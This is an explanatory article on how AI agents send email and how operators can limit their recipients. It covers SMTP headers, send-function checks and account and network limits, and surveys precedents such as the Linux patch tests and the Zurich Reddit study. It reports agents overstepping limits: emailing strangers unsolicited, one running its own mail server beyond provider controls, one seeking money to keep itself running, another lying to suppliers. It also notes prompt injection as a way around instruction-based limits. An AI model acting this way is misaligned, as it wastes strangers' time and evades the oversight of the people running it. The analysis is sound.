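# Limits on whom AI agents can email and message in live experiments

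## How an AI agent sends messages to people

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a mail program. Researchers and hobbyists have given agents working email and social media accounts to see what they do with them, and some of those agents have written to people who never agreed to take part. To try to prevent this, experimenters may give the agent its own mailbox, keep a list of permitted recipients, cap the number of messages, have a human approve new contacts, or have another program play the recipient. How much each measure can prevent depends on the route a message takes from the model to an inbox.

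### Agents, operators and live experiments

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had earlier collected 211 definitions from Twitter users, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping point. Willison also argues that a human, unlike software, can take responsibility for an action. Responsibility for what an agent does falls to its operator, the person or organisation that runs it.

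*How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains how a model uses tools. The operator's program gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. The model cannot run the tools itself, so it outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The program carries out the request and puts the result into the next prompt, and the model then outputs another request or a final answer. The guide gives sending an email as an example of something a model can describe but only a tool can do. Because the model receives only the tool's description and result, not its code, an operator can write the code to refuse to send a message and tell the model only that it was not sent.

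In a live experiment, an agent's actions reach real services and can reach real people. A closed test instead uses simulated recipients, which are programs that answer in place of people. Closed tests are safer and easier to repeat, but they leave little to observe in some tasks, such as organising an event or running a shop, where the result depends on whether people choose to come or buy. The AI Village is a public project in which a group of agents pursues shared goals on the open internet. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, its agents have been set to organise a park clean-up and compete to sell merchandise. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes it as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. She cites recent work on "open-world evaluations", which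 argues that researchers have to study agents over long periods in rich surroundings to learn how they would function in real workplaces. That argument is reasonable, but researchers give up a good deal of control at a field site, and the people an agent meets there have usually not volunteered.

Another reason to give agents real accounts is that much of the web requires a login. Binksmith's team gives every agent an account on Google Workspace, Google's mail and office software for organisations, and the agent can then use "Sign in with Google" on many other sites. Some agents have joined Substack, Twitter and the merchandise service Printful this way. An agent may therefore have a working mailbox even when its task gives it no reason to write to anyone.

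### One email from goal to delivery

Suppose an operator gives an agent the goal of organising a park clean-up. The agent searches the web for local volunteer groups and finds a contact address on one group's page. The address enters the prompt as ordinary text, and usually nothing on the page indicates whether the address's owner would welcome a message from an AI. The agent writes a subject line and a few paragraphs, then outputs a request to call the send function with the address, subject and text as inputs.

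The operator's program turns this request into a message. Google's *Create and send email messages* describes the steps for Gmail. The program builds a message with To, From and Subject lines, encodes it as a string of characters and passes the string to the messages.send method. Google's sample Python code does this in about twenty lines, none of which checks the address against a list or waits for a person to approve the message. The operator has to add any such check. Gmail returns an identifier for the sent message, which the program can pass back to the model as the result of its request.

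From here on the mail service does the work. Mail servers pass messages to one another under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), and Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, gives the specification. The sending server looks up which machine accepts mail for the recipient's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, and opens a connection to it. It then issues a short series of commands:

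- MAIL gives the sender's address, to which error reports go.
- RCPT gives the address of one recipient, and the server repeats the command for each further recipient.
- DATA carries the message itself.

The message may pass through several servers. Each server that confirms receipt takes over responsibility for the message and must either deliver it or report the failure. SMTP has no command for recalling a message after that. Any limit meant to keep an agent's email from reaching a stranger therefore has to act before the handover, which in practice means on the operator's side or at the operator's own mail provider.

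The provider is well placed for this because ordinary mail programs rarely contact the recipient's server directly. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft successor to the 2008 standard, notes that they now more commonly hand outgoing mail to a "submission server", which accepts messages from users and sends them on. Everything an agent sends from a normal mailbox passes through such a server.

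### Visible recipients and envelope recipients

An email carries its recipients' addresses in two places, much as a paper letter may have one address typed at the top of the page and another on the envelope. The visible addresses are in the header, the block of lines above the text. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard for laying out a message, defines three header fields for recipients. The To field lists the primary recipients. Cc ("carbon copy") lists others who should receive the message, though its content may not be directed at them. Bcc ("blind carbon copy") lists recipients whose addresses the others should not see.

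The envelope recipients are the addresses that the sending server gives in its RCPT commands, and these addresses alone determine where the message goes. Klensin's 2008 standard states that envelope and header addresses have no inherent relationship, and it forbids servers from using the header to work out the final route.

In everyday mail, the envelope and the header list the same recipients because software copies the header addresses into the envelope. When a mail program supplies no separate envelope, the standard recommends turning each To, Cc and Bcc address into a RCPT command and then deleting the Bcc line. Gmail also takes recipients from the header, and Google's *Method* page for sending drafts states that a draft goes to the addresses in all three fields. The most common exception is a blind copy, where the recipient is on the envelope but not in the header that the other recipients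 see.

A program that limits whom an agent can email needs to check the To, Cc and Bcc fields, because a stranger could be in any of them. Checking all three catches every recipient as long as the mail service builds the envelope, the list of addresses it delivers to, from the header. The check can fail if the agent can run its own mail software, because that software can put different addresses on the envelope.

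Even a careful reading of the header misses two further cases, mailing lists and replies to all. A message to a mailing list goes to every subscriber, although the sender's envelope shows only the list's address, which may well be a permitted one. Resnick notes that some mail programs have automatic reply commands that copy in everyone who received the original message. An agent that uses such a command to answer someone it knows may also write to several people it doesn't know, unless something checks those addresses too.

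Mail servers also accept or reject each recipient separately. In a sample session in Klensin's standard, Smith writes to Jones, Green and Brown at another host. The receiving server accepts Jones and Brown but returns an error for Green, who has no mailbox there, and the message goes to the other two. An operator who writes a check on outgoing mail must choose whether one forbidden address blocks the whole message or only that person's copy.

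### A send function or a whole computer

The agent in the clean-up example had a "send email" function. If that function is its only connection to the outside world, the operator can easily limit whom the agent emails. Every message reaches the operator's program as a request with the recipient in a labelled field, and the program can read that field and refuse the request before anything leaves the machine.

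Many agents have far more than this. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, another of the company's developer guides, describes 17 tools that let a model operate a desktop computer by taking screenshots, moving the mouse, clicking, scrolling and typing. An agent with these tools can send an email as an office worker would, by opening a browser, going to the webmail page, typing an address and a message, and clicking the send button.

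When an agent sends an email by controlling the mouse and keyboard, its final request to the operator's program is for a left click at a certain point on the screen, say 640 pixels across and 60 down. This request has the same form as one to close a window and has no field for the recipient. If the agent typed the address earlier, the program received it as text, in the same form as search terms and file names. An agent that picks a contact from a menu need not type the address at all. To recognise the click as sending an email, the program would have to interpret the screenshot.

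The model may return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and another click. Anthropic warns that such a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn, and tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to place the check before each action. An operator who reviews only the first action of each response could let an email go out unreviewed.

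An agent with a whole computer can also send messages in more than one way. According to Anthropic's guide, a model typically has a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard. One agent in the AI Village cannot process images and so cannot use the webmail page, so the organisers gave it a script that operates Gmail from the command line. A capable agent with the right credentials could write a similar script itself. An agent can also reach people without using an email function, through contact forms, comment sections and direct messages on social networks.

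### Four places for a limit

An operator can place a limit on the agent's contacts at four points along this route.

| Where the limit sits | Example | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | A line in the prompt that tells the agent to write only to certain people | The model, by complying |
| The send function | An outbound check, code that accepts or refuses each message before it leaves | The operator's program |
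| The account | A setting that restricts delivery to certain addresses | The mail provider, as the account's administrator has configured it |
| The network | A firewall that lets the agent's computer reach only certain websites | The operator's firewall or proxy server |

Instructions cover the most channels. A sentence that forbids writing to strangers applies to webmail, contact forms and direct messages alike, and it is easy to add, but it works only if the model obeys it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands in a web page or an image even when they conflict with the operator's instructions. Planting such commands is usually called prompt injection. The company trains its models to resist it and runs software that scans tool results for it, but still tells developers to take their own precautions. An agent with a mailbox is exposed because anyone who knows the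 address can send it text.

An outbound check in the send function is more dependable, because the operator's code runs the same way whatever the model outputs. However, it covers only the messages that pass through it. Even Gmail alone has two ways to send a message, directly or from a saved draft, and a check on one leaves the other unchecked if the agent can use both. If a single send function is the agent's only tool, the check covers every message it sends.

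A limit on the account takes effect later, at the email provider. By default, people in a Google Workspace organisation can exchange mail with any address. Google's *Restrict email messages to authorized addresses or domains only* describes the "Restrict delivery" setting, which lets an administrator limit them to approved addresses or domains. Google gives the example of a school that lets students email only staff and each other. Because the restriction applies to the account, it should hold whether the agent uses the webmail page or a script. It does not cover a second mailbox that the agent opens with another provider, or a Twitter account.

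Network limits can restrict which sites an agent uses to send messages. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists among its precautions limiting internet access to an allowlist of domains, which blocks every site not on the list. The stated purpose is to reduce exposure to malicious content, but the measure also keeps the agent away from other mail providers, social networks and most contact forms. It is poorly suited to limiting individual recipients, because browsers encrypt their traffic to webmail sites. An ordinary firewall can detect that the agent is using Gmail but not whom it is writing to.

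An operator who gives an agent a whole computer would therefore need both the account limit and the network limit to come close to what one outbound check achieves for an agent with only a send function. Even then, the agent could contact a stranger through any permitted website that has a contact form.

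## What makes a message unsolicited

Before setting any of these limits, an operator has to decide which messages to stop. The obvious candidates are unsolicited messages, which the recipient neither asked for nor agreed to receive. Whether a message is unsolicited depends on what the recipient did beforehand, not on what the message says, how well the agent wrote it or how many other people received it.

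### Spam, unwanted mail and deceptive mail

In everyday speech "unsolicited email" and "spam" mean much the same thing, but anti-spam organisations use "spam" more narrowly. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk. According to Spamhaus' *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003), a message is unsolicited if the recipient has not given verifiable permission for it, and bulk if it is one of a larger set with substantively identical content. PerfectMail's *The Definition of Spam* (2012) repeats this definition and gives examples of mail that meets only one condition, such as a job enquiry (unsolicited) or a newsletter to subscribers (bulk). Anti-spam laws use their own definitions.

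The bulk condition suits agents badly because it assumes the sender gives everyone the same text. A stricter version of the test, reproduced by the South African site Vanilla, counts a message as spam only if the recipient's identity is irrelevant to it. An agent can write a different letter to each of ten thousand people and mention each person's work, and none of those letters would be spam by that test. Blocklists get around this problem by treating one unrequested email as a sign that the sender is probably mailing many others, as Word to the Wise's *Define "spam"* (2010) explains. Whether a message is unsolicited is a better test for operators because they can apply it to a single email.

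Unwanted mail differs from unsolicited mail because it depends on how the recipient feels about a message after it arrives. People tire of newsletters they signed up for, and they are sometimes glad to hear from a stranger. The science writer John Horgan received an unsolicited, flattering email from an agent named Wren and responded with a hostile blog post, *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (Horgan, 2026). The philosopher Henry Shevlin was intrigued by a similar unsolicited email and wrote back. An operator cannot know in advance how a recipient will react, but can usually find out whether the recipient asked to be contacted.

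Deception is a separate fault from being unsolicited, and a solicited message can still be deceptive. In October 2026 the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack received an email praising his book from a Gmail address in the name of the bestselling author David Epstein. *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026) describes how he replied in earnest and had a response by the next morning. His reply solicited that response, but it was still part of a scam run with a language model's help.

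### Polite, relevant and still unsolicited

Even an honest, well-informed message can be unsolicited. On 8 September 2026 the developer Jonas Kgomo received an email about his publishing tool from "Christopher", an agent on iLands, a platform whose agents look for paid work. Christopher named the tool's real competitors, offered to write a short memo for a fee, disclosed that it was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer". In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo asks separately whether such an email is relevant, whether he invited it, and whether the sender respects a refusal. Christopher did well on relevance and promised to respect a refusal, but Kgomo had not invited the email.

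*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) prints an email to the security expert Bruce Schneier from an agent that identifies itself as an instance of Claude. The agent said its operator had given it a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It listed three rules: not to borrow the operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. All three concern honesty, so the agent could obey them and still email any stranger. It had also set up its own mail server, so a limit at an ordinary mail provider would not have stopped it.

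### The letters to Shevlin, Berg and Ord

The best-known agent emails of 2026 went to people who study the minds or moral status of AI systems. Much of the later coverage draws on the New York Times report *Study A.I. Consciousness?* and describes letters to Shevlin, Cameron Berg and Toby Ord.

Shevlin, then at the University of Cambridge, received his email in late February under the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The agent introduced itself as Claude Sonnet with memory that lasted between sessions. It wrote to discuss his recent paper on how to think about AI minds, and said his work addressed "questions I actually face". Shevlin posted about the email, saying it would have seemed like science fiction a couple of years earlier. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied that in a way it was still science fiction. He thought Anthropic had in effect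 told Claude to play an assistant unsure of its own consciousness, and that Claude could equally well have played a quite different character.

At that point nobody had come forward as the operator. Landymore pointed out in *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* that a person might have written the email or told an agent to write it. The operator, a Stanford student named Alexander Yue, took most of a month to identify himself on X. Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Yue and Shevlin for Fast Company in *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*. Yue had written the agent in 306 lines of code, given it web access and a limited budget, and told it to decide for itself what it wanted to do. By his account, the agent chose Shevlin on its own, along with a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind, who did not answer.

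Shevlin answered, but the agent never read his reply. Yue told Fast Company that an error may have caused this, whereas Faisal (2026), in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious*, writes that the agent had used up its budget. Shevlin, who has since joined Google DeepMind, now receives many such emails. Since September, some agents have asked him for paid work, and one called Pip offered him a daily diary entry for $25.

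Some months after Berg published a study of whether language models report subjective experience, he heard from "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* quotes its offer to make its "first-person access" to the subject useful to his research. The Latvian news site nra.lv also summarised the Times report in *Mākslīgā intelekta apziņas pētnieki saņem dīvainus e-pastus no mākslīgā intelekta* (2026), where Berg says he has had quite a lot of emails like this. Neither outlet names an operator.

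The agent that wrote to Ord, an Oxford philosopher, in the summer of 2026 was seeking money to keep itself running. It told him that he had thought carefully about "AI welfare economics" and that it wanted him to see the numbers. The two articles don't name this agent's operator either, and neither reports a reaction from Ord. According to a screenshot that Kgomo reproduces, Ord received another agent email on 2 September from "Sam Ellis", a self-described AI journalist researching agents that ask people for help or funding. Sam Ellis wrote that a human operator reviewed decisions about publication, but Kgomo notes that this does not mean the human had approved the email to Ord.

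All of these letters were unsolicited. Publishing a paper invites responses from readers in a general sense, but none of the three men had asked to hear from an agent. For Berg and Ord, the public record doesn't show whom they could have asked to stop the letters.

### Hard cases

Other messages are harder to classify, usually because the recipient has done something that looks like an invitation.

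**A reply to someone who wrote first.** The newsletter writer Conor Bronsdon saw Pip's email to Shevlin online and emailed the agent himself, an exchange he describes in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026). Pip's answer was solicited because Bronsdon wrote first. Someone who writes to an agent gives it permission to answer on the same subject, and can withdraw that permission. The permission does not cover other people the agent copies in or a later, unrelated sales pitch.

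*The working definition of spam*, a page of notes at the University of Oregon, counts an implicit request for email as a request. By that definition, a volunteer group that publishes a contact address for enquiries has asked for questions about volunteering, and an agent organising a park clean-up may send one. Spamhaus requires verifiable permission, which a published address hardly gives. The looser definition is closer to how people use such addresses, as long as the message fits the group's purpose in publishing the address. It is less clear whether a group that invited enquiries from the public meant to include software.

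A journalist's tip line is an open request for information from strangers, so a real tip from an agent is solicited, but a plea for money sent to the same address is unsolicited. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that agents have been writing to the news site Futurism to beg for $20.

Git, the software most programmers use to track changes to code, stores an email address with each change to show who made it. Anyone can read these addresses in a public project. A programmer who leaves an address there has agreed only to be credited for the code, so a message to that address is unsolicited. Sending one would need a justification, which a serious bug in that code might provide.

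Language models sometimes make up plausible email addresses. If no such mailbox exists, the receiving server refuses the message and nobody receives it. The operator should still record a failure, because the agent would have emailed a stranger if the address had existed. A made-up address can also be a spamtrap, an address that its owner has given to no one and uses to catch senders who mail without permission. Word to the Wise notes that many Spamhaus listings rely on mail to such addresses.

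Someone who posts publicly on social media invites comments under the post, but does not invite anyone to look up their private address. After Shevlin posted about his letter, more agents saw the post and emailed him with follow-up questions. Kgomo mentions that the founder of DB Pro, a software product, received emails from two agents after posting on the forum Hacker News.

### A café's suppliers and the police

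A company that trades with an agent-run business has agreed to some correspondence, but may not know that an agent runs it. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, gave an agent called Mona the lease of a café in Stockholm, starting capital and the task of making a profit. Mona secured permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and hired staff, according to Euronews (2026). According to the company's post about the project, excerpted by lukaspetersson in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, Andon Labs moved from an earlier shop in San Francisco to "add European bureaucracy". The test was therefore meant to include dealing with public officials.

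Willison (2026) quotes the post at more length. In its first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and it later bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. After a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had generated of a street it had never seen. The police returned the application for revision, but Mona eventually got the permit.

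Few of these messages were unsolicited in the ordinary sense. Suppliers want orders and expect corrections to them, and the police run an online service to receive applications. It can be unclear how far a business relationship extends. SC Media gives the example of retailers who think a past purchase entitles them to send customers advertising. A cancellation falls well within the relationship. But the suppliers had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and police staff could hardly decline to process an application.

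Willison thinks it unethical to run experiments that affect real systems and "steal time from people". He considers the café experiment worse than the unsolicited thank-you email that the programmer Rob Pike received from the AI Village. He wants human operators to stay involved in any outbound action that affects other people.

Andon Labs has given a general rationale, though not in answer to Willison. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told AFP in an interview carried by Nova News (*Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*) that AI will be a big part of the job market, and that the company wants to find out what ethical questions arise before that happens. This is a good reason to study agents that run businesses, but it does not explain why a supplier should receive the agent's mistakes unchecked. The company also had some warning. Daily Sabah reports that its agent had lied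 to suppliers about competitors' prices in an earlier vending machine simulation. A human who reviewed Mona's outgoing mail could have saved every faulty draft as data and sent the supplier one clear correction. Andon Labs would then have learned less about how suppliers react to an unsupervised agent, but the suppliers had not volunteered to be studied.

### The argument from attention

Willison's complaint about stolen time applies to a polite letter as well as to a botched order. It can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

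1. Dealing with a message takes some of the recipient's time and attention, even if the recipient only glances at it and deletes it.
2. The recipient cannot avoid this cost, because judging a message requires looking at it.
3. A sender needs either the recipient's permission or a good enough reason to impose the cost.
4. In a live experiment the operator gains the results or the entertainment, while the stranger has given no permission and often gains nothing.

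Therefore an operator who lets an agent write to strangers wrongs them, unless there is a good enough reason for the particular message.

The natural reply is that the third premise sets too high a standard, because an email takes only a few seconds of somebody's time and so needs very little justification. People write to strangers every day to ask for jobs or advice, and few would call that a wrong. Some recipients also enjoy the contact, as Shevlin seems to have done.

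A bad email takes up only a few seconds of the recipient's time, but Kgomo argues that better writing makes the problem worse, because he has to think about a plausible criticism of his own project before he can dismiss it. Shevlin spent long enough on the agent's letter to write a reply, which the agent never read.

The main counterargument is that the emails add up. If a thousand operators each let an agent send one email to the same well-known researcher, and each email takes 30 seconds, the researcher loses more than eight hours. Human letter-writers rarely cause this because a thoughtful letter also takes time to write, and an agent removes most of that restraint. Spam is a precedent of sorts. Wikipedia's *Email spam* traces it to a message that Gary Thuerk sent to 600 people in 1978, which earned him a reprimand, and cites an estimate that spam cost businesses about $100 billion in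 2007.

Evidence of such numbers is still patchy. The AI Weirdness blogger received six emails from an agent within a minute, and *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports agent mail on a large scale. Tangermann likewise describes Futurism's newsroom as bombarded. But as Kgomo points out, a few recipients' examples do not establish how many people agents have contacted, and a claim about scale would need delivery records over a defined period. Researchers on AI consciousness have little capacity for more mail because, as *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* records, they were already getting more and more of it from members of the public who believed a chatbot was conscious.

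The rejoinder also depends on the premise that operators should follow only rules that would be tolerable if everyone followed them, because a single email from one operator's agent does not fill anyone's inbox. This principle is plausible, and people already apply it to littering, but readers who reject it will find the argument much weaker against a single careful email than against a campaign.

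Shevlin told Fast Company that he might need his own agent to filter these emails. A good filter would undermine the second premise, since the recipient would no longer have to look at every message. But the recipient would have to set up and pay for protection against other people's experiments, and the filter would sometimes discard a message worth reading.

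## Field experiments that contacted people without consent

According to the argument from attention, a sender may write without permission if the reason is good enough. Universities have had to judge such reasons for decades, because some studies work only if participants don't know they are being studied. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have sent messages to thousands of unwitting people. Some of these studies had a review board's approval and drew little complaint, while others led to a public apology.

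### Informed consent and its exceptions

Informed consent requires researchers to tell people what a study involves and what could go wrong, and to include only those who then agree. In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule requires this for research that most federal agencies conduct or fund. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) checks a study before it starts.

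The board can also waive consent. Prisma Health's *Waiver of Informed Consent Guidance* (2022) cites the provision, 45 CFR 46.116(f)(3), under which a board must first find and document that certain conditions hold. There are five:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information or biological samples, the researchers could not practicably use them in a form that hides whose they are.
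4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

An older version, which the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces, lacked the third condition.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent and HIPAA authorization* interprets "daily life" as the daily life of an average person. On that reading, researchers can't justify sending someone abuse because that person already receives a lot of it.

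Under guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), a study meets the second condition only if asking people first would make the study impossible or threaten the validity of its results, not merely if consent would be hard to obtain.

The fifth condition usually leads to a debriefing, which Zong (2018), in *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface Designs for Debriefing Online Field Experiments*, describes as telling people that they took part and giving them control over their data. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), gives a similar list. She adds that the knowledge gained must justify waiving consent, and that researchers working inside a community need permission from whoever is in charge of it, as they would from a school's administration.

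### Fictitious job applicants and students

Employers who discriminate rarely admit it, and some may not realise they do it. Economists therefore use audit studies, in which they send matched requests that differ only in a detail such as the sender's name.

The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a name common among either white or Black Americans. Résumés with names common among white Americans got callbacks 9.65% of the time, about 50% more often than otherwise similar résumés with names common among Black Americans (6.45%). Researchers have since repeated the design in many countries.

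For *Temporal Distance and Discrimination* (2012), Katherine Milkman, Modupe Akinola and Dolly Chugh posed as prospective doctoral students and emailed 6,548 professors at American universities to request a short meeting, either that day or a week later. The names signalled the student's sex and ethnicity. When the meeting was a week away, professors agreed to see white men 26% more often than women and minorities, but for same-day requests the gap almost vanished. The professors learned of the experiment afterwards.

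Both teams deceived every recipient, but the design fits the waiver conditions well. Recruiters read unsuitable applications every working day and professors get many emails from hopeful students, so one more adds little risk. Recipients who knew about the test would take special care to be fair, which would make the results worthless. The emails did take up recipients' time, however. If each professor spent five minutes on the request, the experiment used about 545 hours.

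### Princeton's emails to websites

In 2021 researchers at Princeton and at Radboud University in the Netherlands used the audit method to study how websites respond when people ask to see their personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) give people this right. According to *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, 2021), the researchers' program looked for each site's privacy address and gave the result a confidence score. It sent nothing when the score was low, a message describing the study when the score was higher, and one or several emails from invented users when the score was highest.

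These emails came from domains such as novatormail.ru. According to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, they asked for a response within 45 days and did not mention Princeton or research. It also reported that some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit. Jeff Kosseff, who had practised privacy law for more than a decade, said that even he would have had to do some research to answer one. Many small sites would have to pay outside lawyers, he pointed out in a comment quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021). One of the sites contacted belonged to Privoxy, a free-software project.

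Princeton's IRB had reviewed the plan beforehand and decided it was not human-subjects research, because it concerned the policies of websites. Jonathan Mayer, the senior researcher, stopped the emails on 15 December and apologised three days later. The team then wrote to recipients again, telling Privoxy on 28 December to disregard the earlier email (Princeton Privacy Study, 2021). On 31 December the researchers deleted every response, so the study produced no results, although recipients had spent time and perhaps legal fees on it.

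*Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023) studied much the same subject without invented people. It examined whether Android app developers obey the CCPA. Californians used their own legal rights to ask companies about their personal data, through the channels the companies prescribed. An IRB declined to review this study too, since it collected no data about individuals. The team still spent over a year working out how to do it ethically, and avoided asking legal questions that might cost a company money or seem like a threat. It conceded that processing the requests would burden some companies, but argued that the public interest outweighed that burden.

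### Flawed patches for Linux

People propose changes to Linux, the free operating system, by emailing patches to maintainers, who check them. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would notice "hypocrite commits", patches that seem to fix a small bug but introduce a security flaw. They sent a few under false names. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux (TechRadar, *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*).

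The first complaints came when Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) apologised for a misleading abstract but defended the project as a way to make the patching process safer. Lu approached the university's IRB only after the work had begun, and the IRB did not treat it as human-subjects research. According to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, this is the usual view of computer science experiments.

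The dispute resumed in April 2021, when another member of Lu's group, Aditya Pakki, sent patches that looked to the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman like more test patches. Dark Reading's *University suspends project after researchers submitted vulnerable Linux patches* quotes his reply that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on". He banned contributions from the whole university and called for a review of everything it had sent before. Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that about seven dozen developers reviewed more than 150 patches, and that Kroah-Hartman reverted 37. A few test emails had thus created work for all these developers, most of it on patches unrelated to the test.

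The researchers apologised within days. In their letter, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Minnesota University Apologizes for Contributing Malicious Code to the Linux Project*, they wrote that they "could not ask the maintainers of Linux for permission" because the maintainers would then have looked out for the patches. The second waiver condition rests on the same reasoning, which is correct for the individual reviewers. But the researchers could have asked a few of the project's leaders without telling anyone else, as companies do when they arrange tests of their own security. They admitted in the letter, as quoted by It's FOSS, that they should have found a way to consult the community. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper, and their department called the project "inappropriately designed" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical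 Advisory Board findings* (2021).

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The closest precedent to an agent experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the member awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The forum forbids undisclosed AI-generated comments, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand such comments to test how persuasive language models are when readers don't expect them.

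Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. A program selected new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as another model had guessed them from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
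- In the "community aligned" condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

For each post, the program generated 16 candidate replies, had a model pick one in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. The program wrote to strangers, though it was hardly an agent because it followed fixed steps.

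Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team started with 34 accounts and that 21 of them were soon shadow-banned, which hid their posts from other users. The moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments, but the archive they later released holds 1,532, from 33 accounts. The draft covers 1,061 posts but analyses only 478, because the team discarded posts that were no longer online. The team's personalised replies to those 478 posts earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for generic replies, 9% for community-aligned replies and 3% for human comments. These rates are less reliable because more than half of the posts are missing from the analysis.

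The accounts posed as people. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a comment from a supposed worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, coded the archive and found that 43% of the comments made a first-person claim to a social, professional or personal identity, too many to be a few lapses that the human reviewer missed.

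The researchers had applied for ethics review in April 2024, as part of a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the ethics committee called this study "exceptionally challenging". Its non-binding advice was to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The moderators say that the team later switched from the "values based arguments" in its application to personalised ones without going back to the committee. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling prompt, in which the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

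It was also hard to determine who was responsible. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher began the study only after leaving in September 2024, and that nobody at the university at the time took part. It had nevertheless given the principal investigator a formal warning.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to prevent publication and informed the forum's members on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University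 of Colorado, described the study as one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

In their defence, the researchers argued that members of r/changemyview ask to hear arguments against their views, which the models provided. They also said that the accounts posted only 10 to 15 times a day, in a forum with about 7,000 posts a day. Their main argument was that people who know they are being tested don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator, who gives no warning. They said the ethics committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical. At first the university partly agreed with the researchers, and told the moderators that the project yielded important insights at minimal risk.

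The researchers soon dropped this defence and offered a "full and deeply felt apology". They also gave up publication and stopped using the data. The university opened an internal investigation, and its ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

### What made the difference

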